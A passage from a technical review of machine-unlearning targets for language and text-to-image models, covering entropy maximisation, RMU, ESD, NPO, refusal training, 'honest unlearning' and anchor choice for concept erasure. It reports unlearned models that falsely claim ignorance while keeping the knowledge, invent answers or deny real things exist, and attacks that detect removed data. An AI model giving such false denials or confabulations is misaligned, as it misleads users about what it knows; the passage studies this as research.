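where P_t is the model's distribution over the next token, U gives each of the K tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/K, and H is entropy, which measures how uncertain a distribution is. Making this loss small is the same as making the entropy large. With 32,000 tokens, the loss is about 10.4 when the model is certain of one token and zero when it has no preference. Unlike gradient ascent, the procedure has a point at which it is finished.

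In one experiment, Llama-3-8B was made to forget 20 real people and then tested on questions about 20 others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original model scored 0.61 on the others, compared with 0.49 after entropy maximisation and 0.24 after gradient ascent. Entropy maximisation also scored slightly higher on forgetting, at 0.93 compared with 0.90. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 51 per cent to 49 per cent after entropy maximisation and to 7 per cent after gradient ascent.

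An even distribution, though, implies more ignorance than unfamiliarity with a concept would. Someone who has never heard of a novelist still knows that "she was born in" usually precedes a place or a date. A model that gives every token the same probability has lost that knowledge too, at least on the prompts it has to forget.

### Random activations

An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) removed hazardous knowledge using a target derived from prompts, before the method switched to a random one. It recorded a model's activations for the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a topic such as bioterrorism, subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations for hazardous texts. The paper described this difference as representing the absence of knowledge, and as more precise than a generic direction.

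Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method that became standard, uses a generic direction. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes how RMU pushes the activations for forget-set tokens towards c·u, where u is a random unit vector and c is a fixed number. A second loss term keeps the activations for harmless text where they were. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses RMU as its comparison on WMDP.

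Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, tested how much the direction matters. They added either a random vector or one that stands for a concept, such as truthfulness, to the activations for hazardous texts. The two forgot about equally well, but the truthfulness vector also changed how the model answered unrelated questions:

| Zephyr-7B, per cent correct | Original | Random vector | Truthfulness vector |
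|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (chance is 25) | 54.4 | 25.6 | 28.2 |
| General knowledge | 58.4 | 55.9 | 54.9 |
| TruthfulQA, one correct answer | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 |

A random vector is close to neutral for a geometric reason. For a concept direction λ and a random direction u, both of length one with d entries, Dang and colleagues show that

$$\Pr\big(|\langle u,\lambda\rangle|\le\epsilon\big)\ \ge\ 1-2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

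The inner product ⟨u, λ⟩ measures how closely the directions of u and λ match, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. With 4,096 entries, the chance that it is within 0.05 of zero is at least 98.8 per cent. This assumes that all directions are equally likely, which isn't true of RMU's usual vector. RMU draws each entry between 0 and 1, so none is negative, and two independent draws have an inner product of about 0.75 once scaled to length one. Random vectors also had side effects in practice. The share of negative film reviews that Zephyr labelled correctly fell from 82.5 to 77.1 per cent with a random vector, although a vector for positive sentiment reduced it much further, to 43.9 per cent.

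Dang and colleagues also found that the random vector has to stay the same throughout training. When they drew a new one at every step, the activations stayed close to the original model's and the model didn't forget. This makes sense because a squared-error loss pulls the activations towards the average of their targets, and random directions that average to zero cancel out. RMU's target is therefore one arbitrary point, the same for every hazardous text.

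### The empty prompt and "everything except c"

For text-to-image models, the obvious neutral output is the noise prediction for an empty prompt, which ESD deliberately overshoots. Write x for the half-cleaned image, and ε(x) and ε(x, c) for the original model's predictions with an empty prompt and with one that names the concept. ESD's target is then

$$\varepsilon(x)-\eta\,[\varepsilon(x,c)-\varepsilon(x)]$$

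Any η above zero moves the target past neutral. Gandikota and colleagues use η = 1 by default, and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* still used that value for ESD in 2026.

How far past the empty prompt should the target go? One answer is to ask what the model would predict for an image of anything except c. A diffusion model's noise prediction is an average over all the clean images that could lie behind x. Some of those show c and the rest don't. If p is the probability that the image behind x shows c, then

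$$\varepsilon=p\,\varepsilon_c+(1-p)\,\varepsilon_{\neg c}$$

where ε_c is short for ε(x, c), and ε_¬c is the prediction for everything except c. Solving for the latter gives

$$\varepsilon_{\neg c}=\frac{\varepsilon-p\,\varepsilon_c}{1-p}=\varepsilon+\frac{p}{1-p}\,(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_c)$$

This has the same form as ESD's target, with η = p/(1 − p). Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, derive the same factor from the probability distributions. The right strength therefore depends on the image and changes as the noise comes off. A real prediction contains thousands of numbers, but one is enough to show the effect. Let ε_c = 2 and ε = 1:

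| p | Correct η | Everything except c | Fixed η = 1 | Empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8 | 0 | 1 |

A fixed η of 1 is right only when p is exactly one half. It is much too strong when the concept is improbable and too weak when the concept has already begun to form.

The empty prompt isn't free of the concept either, because ε_c enters the average with weight p. At the start, when the image is pure noise, p is the concept's share of the training images. That share is tiny for an obscure painter, so the empty prompt is almost exactly "everything except c", but it is much larger for something as common as a human face. Later in the process, if x already looks like a wolf, p is close to 1 and the model will mostly finish the wolf even with an empty prompt. ESD trains on partly denoised images that the model generates from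 prompts naming the concept, so p must often be close to 1, at least early in training.

Because ESD's strength η is fixed, its target also favours images that are unlike the erased concept. Gandikota and colleagues show that the target corresponds to dividing the probability of each image by p^η, where p is the probability that the image shows the concept. Suppose the concept is "wolf", a picture of a dog has p = 0.01 and a picture of a truck has p = 0.0001. At η = 1, the dog's probability is multiplied by 100 and the truck's by 10,000, before everything is scaled to add up to one. Removing wolves exactly would multiply them by 1 − p, which is 0.99 and 0.9999, and would hardly change their relative frequency. This fits a complaint in *All but One* (2023) that ESD tends to turn erased concepts into completely unrelated ones. Koulischer and colleagues add that dividing by p can give weights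 with no finite total, in which case there is no probability distribution to sample from.

They tested the difference on a one-dimensional distribution made of several bell curves, one of them forbidden. The varying strength reproduced the permitted curves, while a fixed strength failed completely, though they caution that the failure may be less severe in high dimensions. They also asked Stable Diffusion 2 for an English breakfast while steering away from "an egg", and both methods removed the egg. When they steered away from "the view of a skyline", which no breakfast contains, the fixed strength still altered the picture, including a teacup, while the varying strength left it almost unchanged.

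Finding p is the difficult part. Koulischer and colleagues estimate it during generation by checking at each step whether the prediction with or without the concept better explains how the image has changed. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) points out that the factor p/(1 − p) is extremely sensitive to p when p is close to 1. The factor is 49 at p = 0.98 and 99 at p = 0.99, so an error of 0.01 roughly doubles the push. Koulischer and colleagues therefore cap p.

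*Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Takagi and Sugiyama, 2026) avoids this estimate by generating many images in parallel and training a small classifier on them to recognise c during denoising. It explicitly defines its target as the original distribution multiplied by (1 − p)^λ. Setting λ to 0 gives the empty prompt's distribution, 1 gives everything except c, and larger values avoid borderline images more strictly. As the number of parallel images grows, the samples approach this target. These corrections change how images are generated but not the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can switch them off. Training the model on the corrected target, as ESD trains on its own target, would avoid that weakness but would still need a good estimate of p.

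### Methods without a target

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, explain why gradient ascent so often ruins a model. Even after the model has stopped giving an answer, the push against that answer stays about as strong as before. Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\log\!\big(1+r^{\beta}\big)\right],\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

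where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and β is a setting. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β = 1, the multiplier starts at 1, falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as probable as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth. NPO therefore slows down as it succeeds, and Zhang and colleagues used it to forget half of TOFU's authors, when earlier methods struggled with a tenth. Their stated goal is a model that behaves like the retrained one. But nothing in the loss describes how that model would answer, and the loss is lowest when the old answer has a probability of zero.

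In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced where the probability goes when unlearning lowers it for the original answer. One TOFU question asks in which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes. After NPO, the model gave a differently worded answer that was still correct, "She mainly writes in English", although two measures indicated that it had forgotten. The probability score for the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and a measure of word overlap with that answer from 1.00 to 0.20.

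To check whether this was an isolated case, they sampled many answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. A language model rated the most probable fifth as closest in meaning to the forgotten answers. Early in training, both gradient ascent and NPO raised the probability of this group. Gradient ascent later destroyed that probability along with everything else, and in one example the model repeated the word "always". NPO kept the probability on these answers. After unlearning with NPO, the model's answers were almost as close in meaning to the forgotten ones as the most probable paraphrases were, and much closer than a retrained model's.

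Much of the probability that the forgotten sentence loses goes to answers that were already likely, which Li and colleagues call the squeezing effect. Their remedy is to suppress those answers too. On WMDP, where chance is 25 per cent, the better version of their method reduced accuracy on biology to 26 per cent and kept general knowledge at 54 per cent. NPO scored 27 and 44 per cent, and RMU 29 and 55. The method still doesn't specify where the probability should go. Entropy maximisation sets a uniform distribution as the target, and if a model reached it exactly, no paraphrase would remain especially likely. This is a good practical argument for a neutral target, even if a person who lacked the knowledge wouldn't produce such outputs.

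### A target for training or a standard of absence

Defenders of neutral outputs can reply that the target is only a training device. They can say that random labels push the model away from what it learned, and that nobody claims a model trained without the data would answer at random. *Random Relabeling for Efficient Machine Unlearning* (2023) takes this position. It aims for a model indistinguishable from a retrained one, and adds randomly labelled copies of the original example to counter its influence. Similarly, Graves and colleagues train for only a few rounds and judge the result by whether attackers can still extract the data, rather than by how random the outputs are.

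The reply is fair, but it doesn't cover all of these methods. Yuan and colleagues argue explicitly that unlearning should aim for the behaviour of an untrained network, and they plot that network's forgetting score beside their results as a benchmark. The early WMDP paper made a similar claim for its novice direction.

If the neutral output is only a means of making the model forget, closeness to it can't be the measure of success, and training has to stop before the model gets there. Deciding when to stop requires another reference. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) uses the retrained model as that reference and finds that existing methods for removing a class don't reproduce its probabilities for the remaining classes, which lets an attacker detect the unlearned images. A developer who chose random labels because retraining was too expensive will usually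 have no retrained model to compare against.

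## Refusal and admitted ignorance

A neutral output can be useless to a reader. Yuan and colleagues asked a model trained by entropy maximisation what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents did for a living. After two rounds of training, its output was a string of word fragments ending in "asdfghjkl". The model still passed TOFU's forget quality test, with a p-value of 0.29. A retrained model writes readable answers, but many of them are false. A chat model can instead reply that it doesn't know.

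Yuan and colleagues recommend this option partly because nobody can predict what a retrained language model would write. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, but a language model could give almost any answer, and few people can afford to retrain one to find out. Methods such as gradient ascent therefore imitate behaviour that no one can describe in advance. They also leave the person who asked for deletion unable to tell whether a wrong answer comes from the unlearning or from the model's usual tendency to make things up, which Yuan and colleagues consider a litigation risk.

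In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) want unlearned models to have *controllability*, the ability to say explicitly, in coherent text that fits the question, that they can't answer. One of their questions asks for the effective date of a contract between two invented companies. The correct date is 06-02-1998. A retrained model answered 05-09-2002, and models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO gave other wrong dates. The LUNAR model replied that it could not determine the date, so a user would know to look elsewhere.

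### Editing the answer to an empty set

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, connect this idea to knowledge editing, a set of techniques for changing single facts in a trained model, such as the name of a president. If f₀ is the original model and X the set of questions to forget, they want an edited model f* with

$$f^{*}(x)=\begin{cases}\varnothing & \text{if } x\in X\\ f_0(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

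The symbol ∅ normally stands for the empty set, but here it stands for a sentence that expresses ignorance and fits the question. Li and colleagues argue that an unlearned model should behave as the base model does on data it has never seen. Developers typically train chat models to admit ignorance in that situation. An expression of ignorance is therefore the model's version of an empty answer, and any technique that can write a new fact into a model can write this expression instead.

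The argument starts from the same standard as retraining and adds a prediction about how a model without the data would respond. The evidence for that prediction is mixed. Shen and colleagues observed that recent chat models admit they don't know when asked about a country with a nonsense name. But their own retrained model invented a contract date, and the TOFU retain model hallucinated most of its answers about unfamiliar authors. *ASRU* (2026) reports that pretrained models for images and text typically don't refuse on their own. A defender could call TOFU an unfair test, because its fine-tuning shows the model thousands of questions about authors, all with definite answers. That may well explain part of the result, but it also means that how readily a model admits ignorance depends on how its developers trained it.

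Li and colleagues made Llama 2 forget 40 general-knowledge facts, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. They measured the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the model's reply. The original model scored 0.82.

| Method | Forgotten facts | Forgotten facts, reworded questions | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| WISE (editing) | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
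| Gradient ascent plus training on retained facts | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Preference training towards "I don't know" | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The results are more informative about editing techniques than about the choice of reference. The method in the last row also aimed for the answer "I don't know", and it did worst on both the forgotten facts and the other facts.

The wording of the target mattered too. When the targets were stock phrases, the model edited with AlphaEdit answered the question about *Pride and Prejudice* with "204 years ago". Li and colleagues therefore had the model write its own admission of ignorance for each question, one that mentioned the subject. Twenty people rated the answers from 1 to 5. The tailored targets raised WISE's score for fitting the question by 0.39 but lowered its score for trustworthiness by 0.23. Both of AlphaEdit's scores rose slightly.

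### Refusals that spread

Researchers have trained models to give such answers for several years. *Knowledge Sanitization of Large Language Models* (2023) replaced private details, such as a street address, with "I don't know" in the training text. It also warned that the model could overuse the phrase, and mixed in ordinary answers to prevent this.

Mixing ordinary answers into the training doesn't always stop a model from refusing questions it should answer. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 to profess ignorance about 20 real people, mixing in correct answers about 20 others. For a further 20 people whom it was supposed to remember, the overlap between its replies and the correct answers fell from 0.78 to 0.002, because it refused almost everything. Yet the probability it gave to the correct answers hardly changed, from 0.34 to 0.36, which suggests that the model still had the knowledge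 but could no longer use it in its replies.

Their remedy is an extra loss on the questions that the model should still answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{AP}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p(y'\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here y is the correct answer to a retained question x, y′ is a stock refusal, and β is a setting. The loss grows when the refusal becomes more probable relative to the answer. With this *answer preservation* loss, the overlap recovered to 0.71 for the people to be remembered and was 0.04 for the people to be forgotten. But accuracy on TriviaQA still fell from 51 to 34 per cent.

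This combination, known as IDK+AP, stops the refusals from spreading but doesn't remove much knowledge. After Yuan and colleagues used it to make a model forget 20 TOFU authors, the model's replies shared almost no words with the true answers. But the model still gave the tokens of those answers an average probability of 0.70, so the training had mainly made a different reply more probable than the true answers.

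### Honest unlearning

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, propose honesty as a standard for unlearning. An honest unlearned model keeps its abilities and its honesty on retained knowledge. On the forget set, it must really have lost the knowledge, acknowledge that it can't answer, and keep to this when asked again. The model is dishonest if it confidently reproduces the forgotten facts, invents something in their place, or admits ignorance and then abandons that position after a mild follow-up. Gu and colleagues therefore reject random outputs that turn into made-up answers and methods that replace a forgotten fact with a plausible false one.

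They tested nine methods on the biology part of WMDP, and none met the whole standard. One was IDK+AP, and three scramble the model's internal activations or predictions (RMU, its variant BLUR, and entropy maximisation). The other five were gradient ascent, NPO and variants of these.

In their main test, Gu and colleagues put 1,200 questions to each model and counted refusals with a program that looks for phrases such as "I don't know" and "unable to answer". Whenever a model refused, they asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" They counted the refusal as stable if the model answered yes or refused again. The table shows the percentage of all questions that each model refused at first and the percentage that it refused stably. It includes ReVa, their own method.

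| Model | Refused at first (%) | Stable refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Entropy maximisation | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| BLUR | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4 | 26.2 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3 | 63.0 |

RMU removes much of a model's ability to answer these questions, but the model rarely admits ignorance. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, the RMU model made up a description. Removing knowledge from a chat model therefore doesn't reliably make it admit ignorance, as one would expect from the empty-set argument.

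IDK+AP has the opposite fault. On a second model, with 8 billion parameters, it raised the refusal rate on open questions from 5.9 to 15.0 per cent, but multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, from 71.1 to 70.7 per cent. Refusal training makes an apology a likely start to an open answer, but a multiple-choice answer must be one of four letters, so the model chooses the option it still rates highest. Only 35 per cent of the trained model's refusals survived the follow-up, compared with 94 per cent of the original model's. Multiplying the refusal and survival rates shows that training did not increase stable refusals, which occurred on 5.6 per cent of questions before it and 5.3 per cent after.

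Gu and colleagues also added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions. The NPO version of the second model chose it 71.0 per cent of the time. When they replaced the text of that option with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I like the weather in California", the model chose it 71.1 per cent of the time. NPO had taught the model to avoid the first four option letters rather than to admit ignorance. They also ran the test on their first model, with the extra option in a random position. The NPO version chose "I don't know" 19 per cent of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The original model chose them 9.9 and 3.7 per cent of the time, so its choices depended more on what the option meant.

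### How ReVa works

ReVa tries to give a model that has already lost the knowledge a stable way to express this. Gu and colleagues first wrote 20 questions that no model could answer, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith from Springfield has in his brain. They put these to a model already treated with RMU, with instructions to admit uncertainty, and recorded its activations just before each reply. The average of these activations is a vector r, which stands for the state in which the model admits ignorance. They then trained the model further with RMU's loss, but with r in place of the random vector:

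$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ReVa}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\big\lVert M(t;x)-c\,r\big\rVert^2\right]$$

M(t; x) is the activation for token t of a forget-set text x, |x| is the number of tokens in the text, and c is a constant. As in RMU, a second term limits how much the model changes on ordinary text.

This took about 6 minutes of training, compared with 211 for IDK+AP. Accuracy on the hazardous multiple-choice questions fell from 64.7 per cent in the original model to 30.6 per cent, while guessing would give 25 per cent. The number of correct answers on a general knowledge test was almost unchanged, at 1,592 compared with 1,591.

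When Gu and colleagues applied ReVa without first using RMU, accuracy stayed at 64.7 per cent and the model refused only 2.4 per cent of the questions. ReVa therefore depends on another method to remove the knowledge, and that method needs its own reference. When they continued for five rounds with reworded questions, the refusal rate fell from 64 to 25 per cent. In multiple-choice questions, the ReVa model chose "I don't know" less than a tenth of the time, about as often as it chose the irrelevant sentence. ReVa had made the model much better at declining open questions, but there was little sign that this improvement extended to multiple-choice questions.

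### Ignorance, refusal and denial

The most basic objection to "I don't know" is that the statement is false if the model does know. IDK+AP often produces exactly this falsehood. The objection is easy to miss because researchers tend to treat three different messages as one:

| Message | What it describes | When it is true |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | the model's knowledge | the model lacks the information |
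| "I won't say" | a rule about its output | the developer has set such a rule, whether or not the model has the information |
| "There is no such thing" | the world | the thing doesn't exist |

Li and colleagues define their target as an expression of ignorance, but their opening illustration is an apology that the model "can't provide" the name of the president, which reads more like a refusal. Gu and colleagues similarly use refusals such as "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism" in their "I don't know" training, and their program counts these together with admissions of ignorance. A model that declines to discuss bioterrorism hasn't claimed to be ignorant, so if it still has the information, the honest answer to the follow-up question "Are you really sure you don't know?" is no. The test counts that answer as dishonest. Some of the instability that Gu and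 colleagues found in refusal training may therefore come from the question they asked.

LUNAR more carefully controls the reason a model gives for not answering. It shifts the activations for forget-set questions toward those for a set of reference prompts, by the difference between the two averages. The reference prompts can be harmful requests, which trigger the model's safety training, or questions about fictitious things, which trigger an admission of ignorance. Using harmful requests could lead the model to call a question about a contract date dangerous. Shen and colleagues therefore choose the layer where the shift makes the model's replies most similar to an admission that it lacks the information and least similar to talk of harm or ethics.

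Fictitious things are also an imperfect source, because the correct answer to a question about an imaginary country is that the country doesn't exist. A vector derived from such questions may therefore contain some denial as well as ignorance. When the subject is real, denial is the most misleading of the three messages, since it gives the user a reason to stop looking. Unlearning can also produce denial without anyone training for it. After Yuan and colleagues used NPO to remove 20 TOFU authors from a model, they asked it about a romance author from Kingston, Jamaica, whom it was supposed to remember. It replied that no renowned romance authors come from Kingston.

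One reply to the charge of falsehood is to match the message to what the developer has done. If the developer has only suppressed the information, "I won't say" is true and "I don't know" isn't. Another reply is to remove the knowledge first, so that the admission becomes true. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, do this with a quantity that they call energy:

$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_{v}e^{z_v/T}$$

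where z_v is the model's raw score for token v, before conversion into a probability, and T is a constant. Large scores give low energy, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model has a confident answer. Their training separates the energy of forgotten and retained material, and a threshold then triggers a refusal when someone asks about the forgotten material. Compared with earlier methods, they report average gains of 25 per cent on Llama models and 33 per cent on Qwen models across TOFU, WMDP and MUSE.

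But energy measures knowledge only indirectly. Subtracting 5 from every score raises the energy by 5 but leaves every probability, and so every answer, unchanged. So high energy alone can't show that "I don't know" has become true. That requires testing whether the knowledge remains inside the model.

### Permitted facts and visible gaps

A refusal can also block too much. If a newspaper withdraws its report of a minister's resignation, a dozen other papers in the training data may still report it, so a model retrained without that report could still state the fact. The answer preservation loss doesn't help a model trained to refuse, because the same question would be in both the set to refuse and the set to answer. If a developer wants the subject blocked anyway, that is a policy choice, and the model's accurate reply is "I won't say" rather than "I don't know".

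The remaining objection is that a refusal may reveal the removal. Suppose, for illustration, that someone tries 1,000 names on a model that has had 10 of them removed and was never trained on the other 990. If the model refuses 90 per cent of the removed names and 5 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, it will refuse about 9 removed names and 50 others. A refused name then has a 15 per cent chance of being a removed one, compared with 1 per cent for a name picked at random, which is a real loss of privacy for a person who asked a company to forget them.

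If the model also refused 90 per cent of the unfamiliar names, a refusal would reveal nothing, and the chance would still be 1 per cent. An admission of ignorance is therefore safest when the model responds the same way to everything it doesn't know. This requires changing how the model treats unfamiliar subjects in general, whereas most refusal training concentrates on the forget set. Consistent responses also don't help with famous subjects. A chat model that has never heard of *Pride and Prejudice* will attract attention however it words its reply, as would a model retrained without the book.

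Other methods also leave traces. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, tested four common unlearning methods on 258 models and identified the removed examples with up to 99 per cent accuracy. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports that a model's answers can reveal that it has undergone unlearning even when the prompts are unrelated to the forgotten material.

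Even retraining can reveal what was removed to someone who has access to the model from before and after. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) found that comparing original and retrained image classifiers revealed more about which examples had been deleted than the original classifier alone. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes a related attack that uses both versions of a language model to extract the deleted data.

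## Replacement by a nearby concept

A text-to-image model has no ready way to indicate that it lacks a concept. Someone who types "an English springer on a beach" expects a picture, and most of that picture depends little on the breed. The sand, the light, the wet fur and the four legs would also be there if the dog were a Clumber spaniel, a heavier and mostly white relative. So perhaps a concept counts as absent when the model draws the closest alternative in its place, here a Clumber.

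Replacing a concept with a nearby one still gives users something they can use. It should also disturb the rest of the model less, because the weights that produce English springers also produce other dogs, and the output for "English springer" doesn't have to change as much. Retraining offers some support for this choice too. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues retrained a classifier without automobiles, it labelled most automobiles as trucks, probably the nearest remaining class.

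### Two early methods

Kumari and colleagues' method from *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, which turns "Grumpy Cat" into "cat", usually goes by the name Concept Ablation. Many later methods have a similar structure, which Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write as

$$\min_{\theta'}\;\lVert\varepsilon_{\theta'}(c)-\varepsilon_{\theta}(a)\rVert^2+\lVert\varepsilon_{\theta'}(n)-\varepsilon_{\theta}(n)\rVert^2$$

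Here θ denotes the original weights, θ′ the edited weights, c the concept to erase, a the anchor, and n a neutral concept that the edit should leave unchanged.

Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich looked for an equivalent in text in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023). A passage about the novels has no single anchor, so they had to estimate, token by token, what a model that hadn't read the books would write next. They first trained a copy of the model further on the books. Tokens whose scores rise in this "reinforced" copy are likely to be tied to the books, and the method lowers their scores:

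$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{base}}-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{base}})$$

ReLU keeps positive differences and turns negative ones into zero, so no token's score rises. Suppose the text so far is "He reached into his bag and took out a", and the original model gives "wand" a score of 5 and "book" a score of 4. In the reinforced copy, "wand" rises to 8 and "book" stays at 4. With α = 1, "wand" falls to 5 − 3 = 2, below "book". If these were the only two tokens, the probability of "wand" would drop from 73 to 12 per cent. With α below one third, "wand" would still score higher than "book", so the result depends on the strength chosen for α.

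The formula has no effect when the original model already gives a name such a high score that more training can't raise it. So Eldan and Russinovich also replaced names from the books with generic ones, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts, and used the model's predictions for the altered text as targets.

### Which neighbour does the least harm

Bui and colleagues doubted that one fixed anchor, such as the empty prompt, could be best for every concept, so they measured how erasing one concept affects others. They chose 25 kinds of object in five groups (dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment), each with a lead concept and four relatives. They picked the relatives from an image classifier's most frequent guesses for pictures of the lead. For example, the classifier's ten best guesses included "Clumber spaniel" for 315 of 500 generated pictures of English springers, and "Border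 collie" for 39. After each erasure, they generated 500 pictures of every concept and counted how often the classifier's top five guesses included the right name.

The researchers first used the empty prompt as the target. This removed English springers completely and badly damaged the other dog breeds, but most other concepts hardly changed. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote (a small gable that holds a church bell), which the original model drew unreliably and which got worse whichever concept the researchers erased. Erasing one concept could also hurt a second more than erasing the second hurt the first. The damage was similarly local in a newer version of Stable Diffusion. Measures based on the classifier's confidence did detect weak effects on less related concepts.

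Next they erased each group's lead concept using seven different targets: a synonym, two close relatives, the broader category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt. The synonym did the least damage but also erased the least. The classifier had "garbage truck" in its top five every time the original model drew a "refuse truck", so training "garbage truck" to look like "refuse truck" requires almost no change. Unrelated targets hurt the relatives about as much as the empty prompt did, probably because turning a springer into a church means overwriting the dog features that other breeds also depend on.

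Broader categories were disappointing targets. Mapping "English springer" to "dog" still damaged other breed concepts, and in three of the five groups a broader category also erased the original concept slightly less well. In every group, the target that best preserved other concepts was a close relative that wasn't a synonym, such as the Clumber spaniel for the English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck.

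Bui and colleagues then automated the choice. Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), solves

$$\min_{\theta'}\;\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\max_{a}\Big[\lVert\varepsilon_{\theta'}(c)-\varepsilon_{\theta}(a)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\varepsilon_{\theta'}(a)-\varepsilon_{\theta}(a)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Training alternates between finding the anchor, or blend of a few anchors, that makes the bracket as large as possible and adjusting the weights to make it small. The search should avoid synonyms, because the model draws nearly the same thing for a synonym as for the concept being erased, which makes the first term small. The second term is large for concepts that the edit has already disturbed, which are mostly neighbours because damage is local.

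The first term also rewards distance, however, so the formula alone doesn't keep the anchor close. Bui and colleagues limit the search to the 100 candidates whose text representations are most similar to the erased concept's, and the list those candidates come from matters a great deal:

| Source of candidates | Erased objects no longer detected (%) | Retained objects still detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
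| Classes of the ImageNet photo collection | 93.5 | 94.4 |
| 3,000 common English words | 87.7 | 85.4 |
| Tokens of the CLIP text encoder | 85.0 | 87.6 |
| ChatGPT's suggestions of similar things | 41.8 | 96.5 |

For "church", ChatGPT's list led the search to "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine". The classifier ranks "church" among its top five predictions for every picture of a chapel that the original model generates. The first term should have prevented the search from settling on such a near-synonym.

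With ImageNet candidates, AGE erased five of ten object classes while largely preserving the rest. The classifier no longer detected 95.7 per cent of the erased objects and still detected 95.6 per cent of the retained ones. The figures were 96.8 and 66.5 per cent for Concept Ablation, and 88.9 and 56.1 per cent for ESD, whose target lies beyond the empty prompt. The results were mixed when neighbouring concepts also had to be erased. In a test that erased all 25 concepts at once, AGE removed 65.6 per cent of the target objects and kept 91.8 per cent of the others, while ESD removed 78.3 per cent and kept 72.1 per cent.

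### Siblings that exclude the concept

In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how close the anchor should be to the target. They erased ten concepts, including the corgi, the Eiffel Tower and the knife, and changed only the type of anchor. They prefer a *sibling exclusive concept*, which belongs to the same parent category as the target but excludes the attributes that define it. A poodle qualifies as an anchor for the corgi because it is a dog that can't be a corgi, but a Welsh corgi doesn't because it is a corgi. The table gives the percentage by which the model's response to each concept fell.

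| Type of anchor | Example for "corgi" | Fall for the target (%) | Fall for its neighbours (%) | Neighbours' fall ÷ target's fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | Welsh corgi | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.33 |
| Visually similar | dachshund | 10.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| General or empty | dog | 12.9 | 2.6 | 0.20 |
| Sibling | poodle | 15.5 | 2.3 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated | banana | 25.3 | 4.5 | 0.18 |

Sibling anchors did the least damage relative to the suppression they achieved (last column). Unrelated anchors had the second-best ratio but suppressed the target far more. Tuning every anchor to the same level of suppression would have been a fairer test and might have narrowed the gap.

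Zhang and colleagues instead combine the two effects in a trade-off score,

$$\text{BCTS}=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{\tau},\,1\right)(1-D)$$

where S is the suppression of the target, D the damage to other concepts and τ a threshold. Once S passes τ, further suppression earns nothing, so the score favours anchors that do enough and then stop. Siblings had the highest average. That is a sensible way to score anchors if τ marks the point where the concept is really gone. In a later test on nine objects, though, τ is 80 per cent of the best suppression among the anchors compared, which makes each anchor's score depend on its rivals. When the anchor for "cat" was the empty prompt, a classifier still recognised 85 per cent of the cats, so S was 0.15. The best anchor reached S = 1, which put τ at 0.8. With D at 0.04, the empty prompt scored (0.15 / 0.8) × 0.96 = 0.18. The sibling, "dog", scored 0.97.

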